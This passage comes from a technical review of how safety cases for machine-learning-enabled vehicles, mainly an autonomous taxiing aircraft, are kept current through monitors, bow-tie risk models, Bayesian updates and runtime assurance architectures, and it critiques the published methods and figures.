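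The display was therefore part of the system, and SGT's tools were on the test aircraft in some form. It is unclear whether the assurance measure ever stopped the real aircraft, and there are no published error rates from a real runway. Measuring them would require an independent and accurate record of the aircraft's position, which the simulator provided automatically.

### Confidence in the Bayesian model

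The Bayesian model updates its estimate of the aircraft's position with every image, but its probability tables and decision trees stay fixed. No component in the experiment learned in service, and the assurance measure was dynamic only in that its value changed as the aircraft moved.

The model also depends on machine learning. The decision trees learned to judge position from labelled images, as the neural network did, and they use the same camera. A dirty lens or an unusual shadow could mislead both. The argument for the taxiing system would need a new branch, with evidence that the trees are accurate in the conditions the aircraft will meet.

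Asaadi and colleagues accept that the model itself needs assurance. They suggest applying their method to it, with sensitivity and specificity as the assurance measures, and argue that the model is simple enough to inspect and formally verify. This argument is convincing for the table of 162 rows, which an engineer could read in an afternoon, but less so for the 280 trees that sort images of 216,000 pixel values each. They leave the reliability of the software that runs the model to future work.

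If the neural network were retrained, the decision trees could stay, because they relate images directly to the true position without using the network. The outlier detector would need updating, since the new network would have different training data. The table *T* would need checking too, because the aircraft's next position depends on its true heading, but the model includes only the network's estimate. If the new network makes different heading errors, the same estimate will correspond to different movements and the old probabilities will be wrong. With online learning, the relationship between estimate and movement could change during a run.

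Later researchers have tried taking the uncertainty from the perception network itself. For the same taxiing problem, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) trains a network to output probabilities for five ranges of lateral error and three of heading error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to check their measurements against one another. A network that outputs its own uncertainty removes the need for separate decision trees, but retraining it changes both the position estimate and the uncertainty, so engineers have to validate both again. The NASA group kept its separate model of the aircraft. Denney and Pai later used the taxiing example to work out how operating data should change the risk assessment between runs.

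## Autonomous taxiing: revising the safety case between runs

The assurance measure covers about the next two seconds and is of no use once the aircraft has parked. The authority that approved the aircraft also needs to know whether, after months in service, the risk is still what it was at approval. Denney, Pai and their colleague Jonathan Menzies addressed this question in 2023, and Denney and Pai published a fuller method in 2024. Both works extend AdvoCATE, the Assurance Case Automation Toolset, which NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) credits to Denney and Pai. The main example is still the taxiing aircraft, but the operating data are hypothetical.

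### From logged data to claims

Denney and Pai distinguish measures, metrics and indicators, which engineers often confuse. A measure is anything directly observable in the system, its surroundings or its development, such as the aircraft's position. A metric is a value computed from measures, such as the number of taxi runs in which a safeguard failed. An indicator, such as "at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations", is a metric with a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation over which to count.

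AdvoCATE links each indicator to the part of the safety case that depends on it, whether that is a claim, an assumption, a requirement, an item of evidence, or an event or safeguard in the risk model. For an automated landing system, Denney and colleagues propose metrics ranging from short landings per 10,000 landings to altitude violations in each ten-second interval of the descent. Short landings matter most, but altitude violations should be common enough to count within weeks.

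The 2023 slides derive thresholds from the probabilities already in the safety case. If an event happened *m* times in *N* tests, its probability is *p* = *m*/*N*, and engineers should expect about *kp* occurrences in the next *k* missions. The threshold is *kp* rounded to the nearest whole number. If the observed count exceeds it, engineers recompute *p* from all the data and use the new value to set the next threshold. Otherwise, they leave *p* unchanged.

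Rounding makes this rule less strict than it looks. With a *p* of 5 per cent and checks every 12 missions, the expected count is 0.6, which rounds to 1. An event that happened exactly once in every 12 missions, a rate of 8.3 per cent, would never trigger an update.

### Colouring the argument

Some data go straight into the argument through conditional evidence, which is coloured green, orange or red. AdvoCATE passes these colours up to the parent claims. A parent is orange if its sub-claims are a mix of green and orange. The strict and permissive rules differ only when a sub-claim is red.

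| Two sub-claims | Parent under the strict rule | Parent under the permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Green and green | Green | Green |
| Green and orange | Orange | Orange |
| Orange and red | Red | Red |
| Green and red | Red | No colour |

The last row covers the taxiing aircraft when the camera images look unfamiliar but the controller is working normally. Under the permissive rule, the parent meets none of the conditions for red, orange or green, so a programmer would have to choose a colour.

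The strict rule suits this case, but not every argument. If two safeguards back each other up, losing one only reduces the protection, so red overstates the loss. Colours also can't show how much protection is left. Denney and colleagues mention finer scales and other theories of uncertainty as alternatives, but in 2024 Denney and Pai turned to the risk model, which quantifies the loss of a safeguard.

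### The risk model

The model is a bow-tie diagram with causes on the left, a hazard in the middle and an accident on the right. The barriers between them are safeguards that stop a cause from leading to the hazard, or the hazard from leading to the accident. A barrier's integrity is the probability that it works when needed.

| Part of the diagram | Taxiing example |
|---|---|
| Causes | The controller malfunctions and steers away from the centerline; the centerline markings are obscured |
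| Barriers before the hazard | Runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy, perception failover |
| Hazard | The aircraft exceeds its permitted distance from the centerline |
| Barrier after the hazard | Emergency braking |
| Accident | The aircraft runs off the side of the runway |

The diagram covers only taxiing at 25 knots at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway without crosswind. Other conditions need their own diagrams. Denney, Pai and Johnson had set out an earlier version of the model for drones in *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS*. They assumed that causes occur independently, and they had already used AdvoCATE for a drone safety case that passed regulatory scrutiny.

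Aviation authorities often classify accidents by severity, from 5 (minimal) to 1 (catastrophic), and by probability, from A (frequent) to E (extremely improbable). Barriers move the runway overrun from category 4A, a medium risk, to 4D, a low risk. Denney and Pai take 4D as the approved baseline.

### Practical drift

The method is meant to detect practical drift, the gradual loss of safety margin as operators relax safeguards and see no harm. In the taxiing example, an airport wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, so operators delay the perception failover that disengages the neural network, or let the aircraft stray further from the centerline before anything intervenes. The aircraft then enters states that the approved safety case ruled out. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with traffic when everyone is speeding, which isn't always unsafe but is riskier.

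This kind of drift comes from inside the system. Weather getting worse or markings wearing away is drift in the environment, which Denney and Pai track through the probabilities of the causes.

They also require engineers to keep counting failures against the original requirement after operators relax a barrier. Counting against the relaxed requirement would remove the evidence that the change had weakened the barrier.

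### The worked example

Before approval, engineers test perception failover 32 times. It disengages the network correctly 24 times and fails 8. Denney and Pai represent its integrity as a beta distribution, a curve that gives a weight to every possible value. The average is 24/32, or 0.75, and the standard deviation is 0.075.

After approval, operators let the aircraft stray further before the failover acts. Over the next 10 taxi operations in these conditions, engineers record 4 failures. Bayes' theorem is very simple for a beta distribution, because updating only means adding the new counts to the old ones:

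new integrity = (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 0.714.

Denney and Pai update the probability of obscured markings in the same way. It was 10/200, or 5 per cent, in the earlier data. They reason that the markings must have been obscured on the 4 occasions when the failover failed, which raises the probability to 14/210, or 6.7 per cent.

AdvoCATE then puts both values back into the bow-tie diagram. The probability of an overrun rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000 operations. The risk ratio, which is the current probability divided by the approved one, is 2.39/1.60 ≈ 1.49. The risk has grown by about half, but the category is still 4D, so someone who looked only at the category would conclude that relaxing the barrier was acceptable.

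Operators then make a second change by permitting larger deviations from the centerline, so emergency braking starts later and its integrity falls to about 0.96. The probability of an overrun rises to about 24 in 100,000, which moves the category from 4D to 4C. This is a medium risk and breaches the target, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

Denney and Pai give the new risk ratio as about 10, which is the increase over the already revised figure of 2.39. Their own definition compares the current risk with the approved baseline, which makes the ratio 24/1.60, or about 15. A fleet manager who restarted the comparison after each change would see a series of modest ratios and miss the total increase, which is how practical drift goes unnoticed.

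Braking has so much influence because every path to an overrun passes through it. The published figures imply that its integrity was about 0.996 before the change, so its failure rate rose from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 25. They also imply that the aircraft needs emergency braking only once in about 250 operations at the baseline, so operations produce less data on braking than on any other barrier, even though braking matters most.

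The target is less clear than the example suggests. Denney and Pai start from one overrun per million taxi operations and assume that a tenth of operations take place in these conditions. They then allow one overrun per 100,000 of these operations, which leaves none of the aircraft's allowance for the other nine-tenths. The approved baseline of 1.60 per 100,000 still exceeds this target. The baseline counts as compliant only because they judge compliance by risk category.

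### Counting demands on the barrier

The two updates in the first step contradict each other. A barrier can succeed only when the threat it guards against occurs. Counting 6 successes and 4 failures therefore implies that the markings were obscured in all 10 operations, but the other update counts them as obscured in only 4.

The size of the error depends on how the two probabilities enter the diagram. If barriers fail independently, the published figures fit the formula

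overruns per 100,000 operations = 0.1 + 120*m*(1 − *r*),

where *m* is the probability of obscured markings and *r* is the integrity of perception failover. The 0.1 is the risk from controller malfunctions. The 120 reflects the chance that the remaining barriers fail too. At the baseline this gives 0.1 + 120 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.60, and after the first change it gives 2.39.

Either of two corrections would make the counts agree. If the markings were obscured in all 10 operations, *m* should be 20/210. If they were obscured only 4 times, the failover failed every time, and *r* should be 24/36.

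| Counts | Obscured markings (*m*) | Integrity (*r*) | Overruns per 100,000 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.067 | 0.714 | 2.39 | 1.49 |
| Obscured 10 times, 4 failures | 0.095 | 0.714 | 3.37 | 2.10 |
| Obscured 4 times, 4 failures | 0.067 | 0.667 | 2.77 | 1.73 |

With consistent counts, the risk has risen by 73 or 110 per cent instead of 49 per cent. The category probably stays the same, since the boundary lies between 2.39 and 24 in 100,000. The larger increase strengthens the example's main lesson, that a category can hide a real increase in risk.

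The error becomes dangerous with more data. Denney and Pai define the number of successes as the number of operations minus the number of failures, so every run on which the markings were visible counts as a success for the failover. If the markings are obscured in 50 of 1,000 operations and the failover fails all 50 times, their definition gives 950 successes, and the integrity rises to 974/1,032, or 0.94. The risk ratio is then 0.27, which suggests that the aircraft has become almost four times safer. Counting only the 50 operations that needed the failover gives an integrity of 24/82, or 0.29, and a risk ratio of 2.7.

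The remedy is to log each demand on a barrier and divide by the number of demands. This is difficult because a person or a detector has to notice when the markings were obscured, including on runs where the failover did not react, and a detector that uses the same camera may miss the same occasions.

### How much ten operations can show

Most of the increase in risk in this example comes from the weather and the runway, although the example is meant to show the effect of relaxing a barrier. The formula gives a risk ratio of 1.13 if only the failover's integrity changes and 1.31 if only the probability of obscured markings changes. Delaying the failover cannot obscure the markings, so this part of the increase is environmental drift by Denney and Pai's own distinction.

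The evidence that the barrier got worse is also weak. If its integrity had stayed at 0.75, it would still fail at least 4 times in 10 demands about 22 per cent of the time. Obscured markings on 4 runs out of 10 are far more surprising, because this would happen about once in a thousand sets of 10 runs if the true rate were still 5 per cent.

Denney and Pai also give the failover its own indicator, at most 2 failures in 10 operations. They chose this limit to match an integrity one standard deviation better than the test average. Four failures breach it, so an engineer watching AdvoCATE's table of indicators would have seen this one turn red even though the risk category had not changed. But a barrier exactly as good as in the tests would breach the limit 47 per cent of the time, and engineers who see false alarms that often will learn to ignore them.

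The Bayesian update, by contrast, reacts too slowly. It assumes the barrier has a single fixed integrity, so it pools tests of the original barrier with data on the relaxed one. If relaxing the barrier had cut its true integrity to 0.6, the estimate would typically still be about 0.64 after 100 real demands. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses a rule for safety indicators on a road vehicle that penalises each violation at once instead of only adding it to the counts.

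Denney and Pai suggest plotting the risk ratio over time and fitting a straight line, whose slope would show the direction and speed of the drift. This should work better than any single ratio, provided engineers always divide by the original baseline. The software doesn't yet report how uncertain each ratio is, because it passes only averages through the diagram. Denney and Pai plan to pass whole distributions instead.

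### Accidents too rare to count

Engineers might hope to skip the barriers and simply count overruns. If an aircraft's true overrun probability were one in a million, the chance of *n* operations without an overrun would be (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the probability is no higher than that, this chance must fall to 5 per cent, which requires

*n* ≈ ln 20 / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million operations.

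A fleet that made 1,000 taxi runs a day would need more than eight years without an overrun to meet the requirement. One overrun would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million operations. The calculation also assumes that neither the aircraft nor its surroundings change in the meantime, even though engineers expect to retrain the system.

An indicator set at the target does not help much either, because an aircraft with three times the permitted risk would still have at most one overrun in a million operations about 20 per cent of the time.

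Accidents are too rare to count, so the bow-tie method involves counting more common events and multiplying their probabilities. This multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently. On a dark, wet runway, the conditions that cause perception failover to fail may well cause the redundant equipment to fail too. If the other barriers were twice as likely to fail whenever the failover did, the risk from obscured markings would double, and separate counts for each barrier would not show it. Denney and colleagues listed dependencies between barriers among the extensions they had yet to make.

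Denney and Pai accept that people may reasonably doubt such small probabilities, and offer the risk ratio as a partial answer. Some errors cancel in the ratio. If emergency braking fails twice as often as everyone believes, both the current risk and the baseline double, and the ratio stays the same. But a cause that nobody thought of adds the same amount to both figures and pulls the ratio towards 1, so drift looks smaller than it is. The ratio is good for detecting change, but it cannot show that the baseline was acceptable, so an authority would still need other grounds for the original approval.

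They name conservative Bayesian inference as another option they have yet to explore. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain the problem it addresses in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Bayesian methods normally need a complete prior distribution, which assigns a weight to every possible accident rate before the data arrive. Assessors tend to choose a mathematically convenient one, as Denney and Pai do with the beta distribution. When the data contain few or no accidents, the result can depend on details of that choice for which nobody has evidence.

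Under the conservative method, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them. If an assessor is 80 per cent confident before operation that the overrun probability is at most one in ten million, that prior assigns 80 per cent probability to a value of exactly one in ten million and 20 per cent to a value just above one in a million. The assessor then needs about 1.7 million operations without an overrun to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the one-in-a-million target. Starting from 90 per cent confidence, the number is about 830,000. Starting from 50 per cent, it is about 3.3 million, slightly more than with no prior knowledge.

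Good evidence from design and testing therefore greatly reduces the amount of operation needed, but ten taxi runs are still far too few to be informative about accidents. For road vehicles, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) likewise concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving. The method can work on barriers such as perception failover because they fail often enough for engineers to learn something from tens or hundreds of demands.

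### What people still have to change

The 2024 version of AdvoCATE reads data from simulations or sensors, computes metrics over many runs and shows which indicators have breached their thresholds. A dashboard ranks hazards by risk and barriers by integrity. The 2023 slides give rules for how the operator and engineers should respond. If the risk has risen but is still below the target, the operator either improves the weak barrier or accepts the increase. If the risk is above the target, the operator stops and engineers reassess the design. If every cause and barrier performs as predicted but the risk of an accident has risen, the design is incomplete. By these rules, the operator has a choice after the first relaxation in the taxiing example but must ground the aircraft after the second.

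None of this changes the argument. Denney and Pai want the argument to follow the bow-tie diagram from right to left, starting with the claim that the risk of an overrun is acceptable and supporting it with claims that the barriers work and the causes are as rare as stated. Each of these claims has an indicator. To check that the argument and the indicators match, they define one operation that extracts the indicators from an argument and another that builds a skeleton argument from a set of indicators. Building a skeleton and then extracting its indicators must return exactly the original set. Extracting the indicators from an argument and then building from them must return a skeleton that the original argument fills out with further reasoning. The check would catch a measurable claim without an indicator or an indicator without a claim, but not a cause missing from both the argument and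 the indicators.

The check also assumes that the set of barriers stays the same. Denney and Pai exclude replacing a barrier from their definition for now, and the 2023 slides list replacing, retiring and modifying barriers as future work. If an airline fitted a different emergency braking system, engineers would have to redraw the diagram, test the new system to get a starting integrity, and write a new branch of the argument. Retraining the network raises a similar problem. The 32 tests of perception failover used the old network, and the new one may fail in situations where the failover reacts too late. Denney and Pai expect that software will eventually make some of these changes and assign the rest to people as tasks.

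*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) describes another NASA Ames project, which used AdvoCATE's bow-tie diagrams to decide what to monitor on a fleet of small mapping rovers. One diagram covered errors in a rover's estimate of its own position. The engineers initially assumed that the two safeguards against large sensor errors would each catch 99 per cent of them. They generated monitors from the written requirements, then tested them by moving a rover on and off a table by hand and watching the violations appear on the ground-control screen. They did not use the test to revise the 99 per cent figure, and were still planning to feed the monitored data back into the assurance case.

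## Fixed arguments with monitored assumptions

Denney and Pai leave people to revise the argument when the risk changes. Other teams in DARPA's program tried to avoid such revisions by using conditional evidence, which is valid only while certain monitored assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the vehicle does something safer, such as braking, but the approved argument stays the same.

Fixed arguments with monitored assumptions suit aviation, where certification assumes that engineers have completely specified and verified a component's behaviour before it operates, as the supplier Collins Aerospace points out. Developers of airborne software must also show that it has no unintended functions, by tracing code back to requirements and checking that their tests have exercised all of it. Neither check helps with a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement and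 a few tests run all the code. Collins therefore accepted that the network might misbehave, and tried to stop this from affecting safety.

### Collins Aerospace's taxiing demonstration

Cofer (2020) describes in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* how the company did this for Boeing's taxiing system. The network still steers by camera. Three monitors that use conventional algorithms also estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline, and a fourth monitor checks the network's input.

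| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity from satellite navigation | First choice |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | When neither of the others is available |
| Network confidence | Compares the images with the training data | To let the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or stop |

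The order makes sense because of how quickly errors build up. If the GPS velocity is wrong by 5 centimetres per second, the position estimate is out by 2 metres after 40 seconds. An acceleration error of 1 centimetre per second squared has the same effect in 20 seconds, because the software integrates acceleration twice to get position.

A monitor selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt, depending on where it is and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. It also avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway, and minimising these was one of the requirements.

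The engineers modelled the system in AADL, a language for describing architectures, and gave the components contracts, each with an assumption about what the component receives and a guarantee about what it delivers. The AGREE tool checks that the contracts fit together and imply the system's requirements. For example, the contingency manager's assumption might be that the selected estimate is wrong by no more than its stated margin, and its guarantee might be that it brakes before the estimate plus the margin reaches the runway edge. AGREE can check the reasoning, but not whether a GPS receiver's margins are accurate.

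The team generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. The Resolute tool produced the assurance case from the architecture model, and the team exported it to AdvoCATE. The case is an argument that the monitors are diverse, the selector and manager are correct, and the contingency actions are appropriate. If engineers add a monitor to the model, they can regenerate the case to match the new design, but the case can still differ from the aircraft if the model does.

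To test the architecture, the team deliberately trained the network badly. A network trained only on morning images steered the aircraft at 4pm, and one trained only on afternoon images steered it at noon. In both tests the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports individual runs but no rates of missed excursions or needless stops, so the tests show that the mechanism can work but not how reliable it is.

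The original taxiing argument depended on G3, the claim that the network is accurate. With trusted monitors and brakes, the claim that the aircraft stays on the runway no longer depends on G3. The network can therefore change through retraining or online learning without affecting the safety claim, as with Vanderbilt's method of checking each command. Only the network confidence monitor then needs updating.

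This is also the aim of F3269, the standard for unmanned aircraft that Collins followed. According to Cofer, the goal was for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let developers change a complex function after certification without recertifying the vehicle. The later edition, published by the standards body ASTM (2021), presents run-time assurance as an alternative or an addition to design-time assurance. Collins did not test a network that learned in service, but a badly trained one is a fair substitute because the position monitors do not depend on why the network is wrong.

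The monitors are not fully independent, because the vision monitor resets the GPS position and the inertial monitor starts from the best GPS or vision estimate. If the vision software misidentified another marking as the centerline, it could pass the error to the other two, and all three would give the same wrong position.

Collins later used the same approach in flight. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration in which a neural network plans how to avoid another aircraft and a backup planner proposes an alternative. Software predicts both aircraft's paths, assesses whether each plan keeps them far enough apart, and selects one. The demonstration included an intentionally defective network. A separate formal analysis found that Boeing's network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did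 not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which shows why a backup is useful.

### Confidence composition

A group led from the University of Pennsylvania monitored the assumptions behind a mathematical proof, whereas Collins mostly monitored the aircraft's position. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) starts with a proof that a vehicle steered by a neural network is safe. The proof holds only if the vehicle starts from a verified state, moves as the model predicts and has sensor errors within set limits. Repeating the proof on board would take too long, so each monitor estimates the probability that one assumption holds, and software combines these probabilities into a measure of confidence that the guarantee applies.

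A monitor's probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that an assumption given a probability of 80 per cent holds about 80 per cent of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues measure the average gap between reported probability and actual frequency, the largest gap, and the largest gap on the overconfident side. The last is the most important for safety, because overconfidence causes missed alarms, which are more dangerous than the false alarms caused by underconfidence.

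To calibrate a monitor, they compare its past outputs with records of whether the assumption held, and replace each output *m* with

*m*′ = 1 / (1 + exp(*c* log(*m*/(1 − *m*)) + *d*)).

They choose *c* and *d* to fit the records, and can give overconfident errors extra weight.

They then need a rule for combining the monitors' outputs. When safety requires two assumptions to hold and their monitors output *M*₁ and *M*₂, the options are as follows.

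| Rule | Combined confidence | Needs joint data from both monitors? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | *M*₁*M*₂ | No |
| Squared product | (*M*₁*M*₂)² | No |
| Weighted average | *w*₁*M*₁ + *w*₂*M*₂, with more weight on the monitor that varies less | No |
| Logistic regression | 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*₀ − *w*₁*M*₁ − *w*₂*M*₂)) | Yes |
| Sequential Bayes | Previous confidence × Pr(*M*₁, *M*₂ if both assumptions hold) / Pr(*M*₁, *M*₂) | Yes |

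The product is the natural choice for independent assumptions, and the average is a strange one. If one assumption is certainly true and the other certainly false, the guarantee does not apply. The product is then correctly 0, but an equally weighted average is 0.5.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the product's calibration error under several conditions. The largest calibration errors of the two monitors must be at most *e*₁ and *e*₂. For any given combined confidence, the two assumptions must be independent. Each monitor must already contain all the relevant information about its own assumption, and knowing the combined confidence must not make either monitor's output more variable. The average error is then at most the larger of 4*e*₁*e*₂ and

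*s*₁*s*₂ + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂,

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the monitors' outputs. With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.3, the limit is about 0.19. For the weighted average, the limit is never below 0.5, which is too loose to be useful.

Overconfidence has a separate limit. If the product is *x*, and *x* is larger than both errors, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least (*x* − *e*₁)(*x* − *e*₂). With both errors at 0.05, a reported confidence of 0.9 guarantees a probability of only 0.72.

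The last step connects the assumptions to actual safety. A vehicle may remain safe even when an assumption fails, so the monitors can raise unnecessary alarms. The average error for predicting safety is therefore at most the sum of three terms: the chance that a run the model cannot explain is safe, the chance that a run that breaks the assumptions is safe, and the combined monitor's own error. The limit on overconfidence needs no such additions, because the proof guarantees safety if the assumptions hold, which makes safety at least as probable as the assumptions.

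### Results for the car and the underwater vehicle

The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems. The first was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must build up speed by rolling back and forth in a valley. They did 2,002 runs and counted a run as safe if the car reached the top within 110 steps. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and sensor noise fell within the verified range. The other checked whether the car moved as the model predicted, which it did not do on a steeper hill.

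The second system, an underwater vehicle from DARPA's program, had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated whether its position and heading were within the verified range, and the other checked its movement against the model. On average, a fin got stuck in a third of the 194 runs and limited the vehicle's turns.

The table shows how well each method predicted safety, with overconfidence and underconfidence weighted equally during calibration. "Overconfidence" is the largest gap in any of ten confidence bands, and a negative value means the method was underconfident in all of them.

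| Method | Car: average error | Car: overconfidence | Underwater vehicle: average error | Underwater vehicle: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified-range monitor alone | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Movement monitor alone | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Squared product | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
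| Logistic regression | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Combining the monitors helped a lot with the car. For the underwater vehicle, the product had almost the same average error as the better single monitor but was less overconfident. Logistic regression did best overall, but it needs records of both monitors running together, so engineers cannot develop and calibrate the monitors separately.

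Giving overconfidence more weight during calibration removed the product's overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but raised the average error from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, it raised the average error from 0.13 to 0.22 and hardly changed the overconfidence. The car's movement monitor gave more cautious estimates on average, but less cautious ones when it reported at least 90 per cent confidence, which is when people are most likely to trust it. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the confidence as an early warning, not as the final decision on safety.

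An average error of 0.1 in a probability is acceptable for an alarm, but too large for an argument about one accident in a million operations. The mathematical limits also cover only two assumptions, and the argument for a real vehicle depends on many more. Some of these may fail together, like the barriers in a bow-tie diagram, and the product of their probabilities can then be misleading.

Retraining is harder here than in the Collins architecture because the proof is about one particular network, so engineers have to repeat it after retraining. If the new proof succeeds under the same assumptions, the monitors and the structure of the argument can stay the same. With online learning, the proof is out of date after the first update.

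### Recomputing risk in a fixed diagram

Vanderbilt's ReSonAte applies the same idea to a bow-tie diagram. Denney and Pai change the probabilities in the diagram between runs, using counts from operation. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, work out before deployment how each probability depends on conditions, and the vehicle then looks up the right values as it drives. If *s* is the current state, including the weather, any faults and the monitors' outputs, the accident rate from one threat is

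threat rate in *s* × (1 − *P*(barrier 1 works in *s*)) × (1 − *P*(barrier 2 works in *s*)).

The software adds up the rates from all the threats. If the total exceeds a limit, the corresponding goal in the assurance case fails and the vehicle can take a safer action, such as stopping.

The main test used a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The threats were pedestrians and other vehicles, and the barriers were the network's own driving and a radar-based emergency brake that worked less well in rain. The researchers estimated the barriers' reliability from simulated scenes, then tested the predictions on 608 further runs. They compared ReSonAte with a constant rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average they observed in those same runs. The log-likelihood, which is higher when predictions fit the results better, was −709.8 for ReSonAte and −740.7 for the constant rate.

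The difference of 30.9 means that the observed collisions were about 26 trillion times as probable under ReSonAte as under the constant rate, if the runs were independent. Averaged over 608 runs, each outcome was only about 5 per cent more probable. The constant rate was still hard to beat, because it was set with hindsight. ReSonAte overestimated the risk when it predicted more than one collision per minute. The car was also dangerous enough to provide plenty of collisions to learn from, and Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary random sampling would seldom find the rare failures of a more refined vehicle.

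The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors and extra sensors it relied on raised the processing time per cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds, an overhead of about 800 per cent, compared with DARPA's first-phase target of 50 per cent.

### Whether a sound argument should ever need revision

These methods fit a strict view of approval. *Assurance 2.0* requires developers to look for defeaters and record the case's answer to each one. A finished case should be indefeasible, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could overturn its main claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls this a "practical" criterion for justified belief. It also argues that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement, so a number like Ruchkin's could be evidence in such a case but could not replace the judgment that no such doubt remains.

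If approval requires indefeasibility, an argument that needs revision after deployment was unsound from the start. Anyone reviewing the taxiing case could ask what happens if A1 fails and the images no longer resemble the test images. A monitor and a safe fallback resolve this doubt in advance, whereas repairing the argument only after A1 fails leaves a known doubt unresolved until then.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, allow parts of a case to change. Their 2024 paper, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, gives the example of a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians. A lesser claim is that the car keeps one metre away from them. Software can count violations of the one-metre claim and adjust confidence in it during operation. But if doubt about that claim spreads to the claim that the car won't hit pedestrians, they conclude that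 the case was deficient.

They also expect the evidence to grow. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, the conservative Bayesian method described in the previous section lets them use *n* hours of failure-free testing to predict about 10*n* more failure-free hours. A small fleet that will operate for 100,000 hours in its first year therefore needs only 10,000 hours of testing, and that year's experience supports a larger fleet the next year. Only the figures in the argument change. However, this reasoning requires the future to resemble the past. Bloomfield and Rushby list software updates among the things that can break that resemblance, and retraining a network is a software update.

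The usual reply is that nobody can specify an open environment completely in advance. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) endorses the description of an assurance case as "a living, cradle-to-grave document", particularly for software that adapts itself. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, adds that a learned system's behaviour depends strongly on its training experience, while the conditions it meets in operation are often noisy or poorly defined. Without a complete list of those conditions, a developer cannot show that the training covered them all.

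Aviation practice supports part of this reply. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that even the best hazard analysis can be imperfect. They describe how investigators study incidents and the FAA orders corrections. They also cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime. Both sides expect some cases to need repair, but they disagree about whether a repair is routine maintenance or a sign that the approval was a mistake.

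The strict view is better for doubts that a competent reviewer could have raised before approval. Changing weather, worn markings and planned retraining are foreseeable, and a developer who treats revision as routine has less reason to deal with them early. The strict view is much less useful for hazards that nobody thought of, because nobody would have recognised at the time that the old argument was unsound.

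### When the monitor is as hard to verify as the network

Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for taxiing, because the runway's position is known and satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position without interpreting images. The collision avoidance system has a similar advantage because the other aircraft broadcasts its position by radio.

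A self-driving car cannot rely on pedestrians to broadcast their positions. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish systems whose guards use no machine learning from systems whose guards need it, usually to perceive their surroundings. Software can check whether a planned movement would hit an object, but only if the perception system has detected the object.

They illustrate the problem with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that received the same information would have had the same difficulty predicting it.

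One alternative is a simpler guard, such as automatic emergency braking, which is easier to verify but covers less. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against side-on collisions at intersections. A guard that brakes too readily also causes abrupt stops, so the main system must drive so as not to trigger it.

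Another option is to use several learned systems with different designs and training data. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. But some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, and showing that the failures are independent would take about as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly.

Sometimes it is easier to change the system's task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track instead of sharing the road, and would then not need sophisticated perception. This makes the argument much stronger, but the customer gets a vehicle more like a tram than a bus that can use ordinary roads.

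### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

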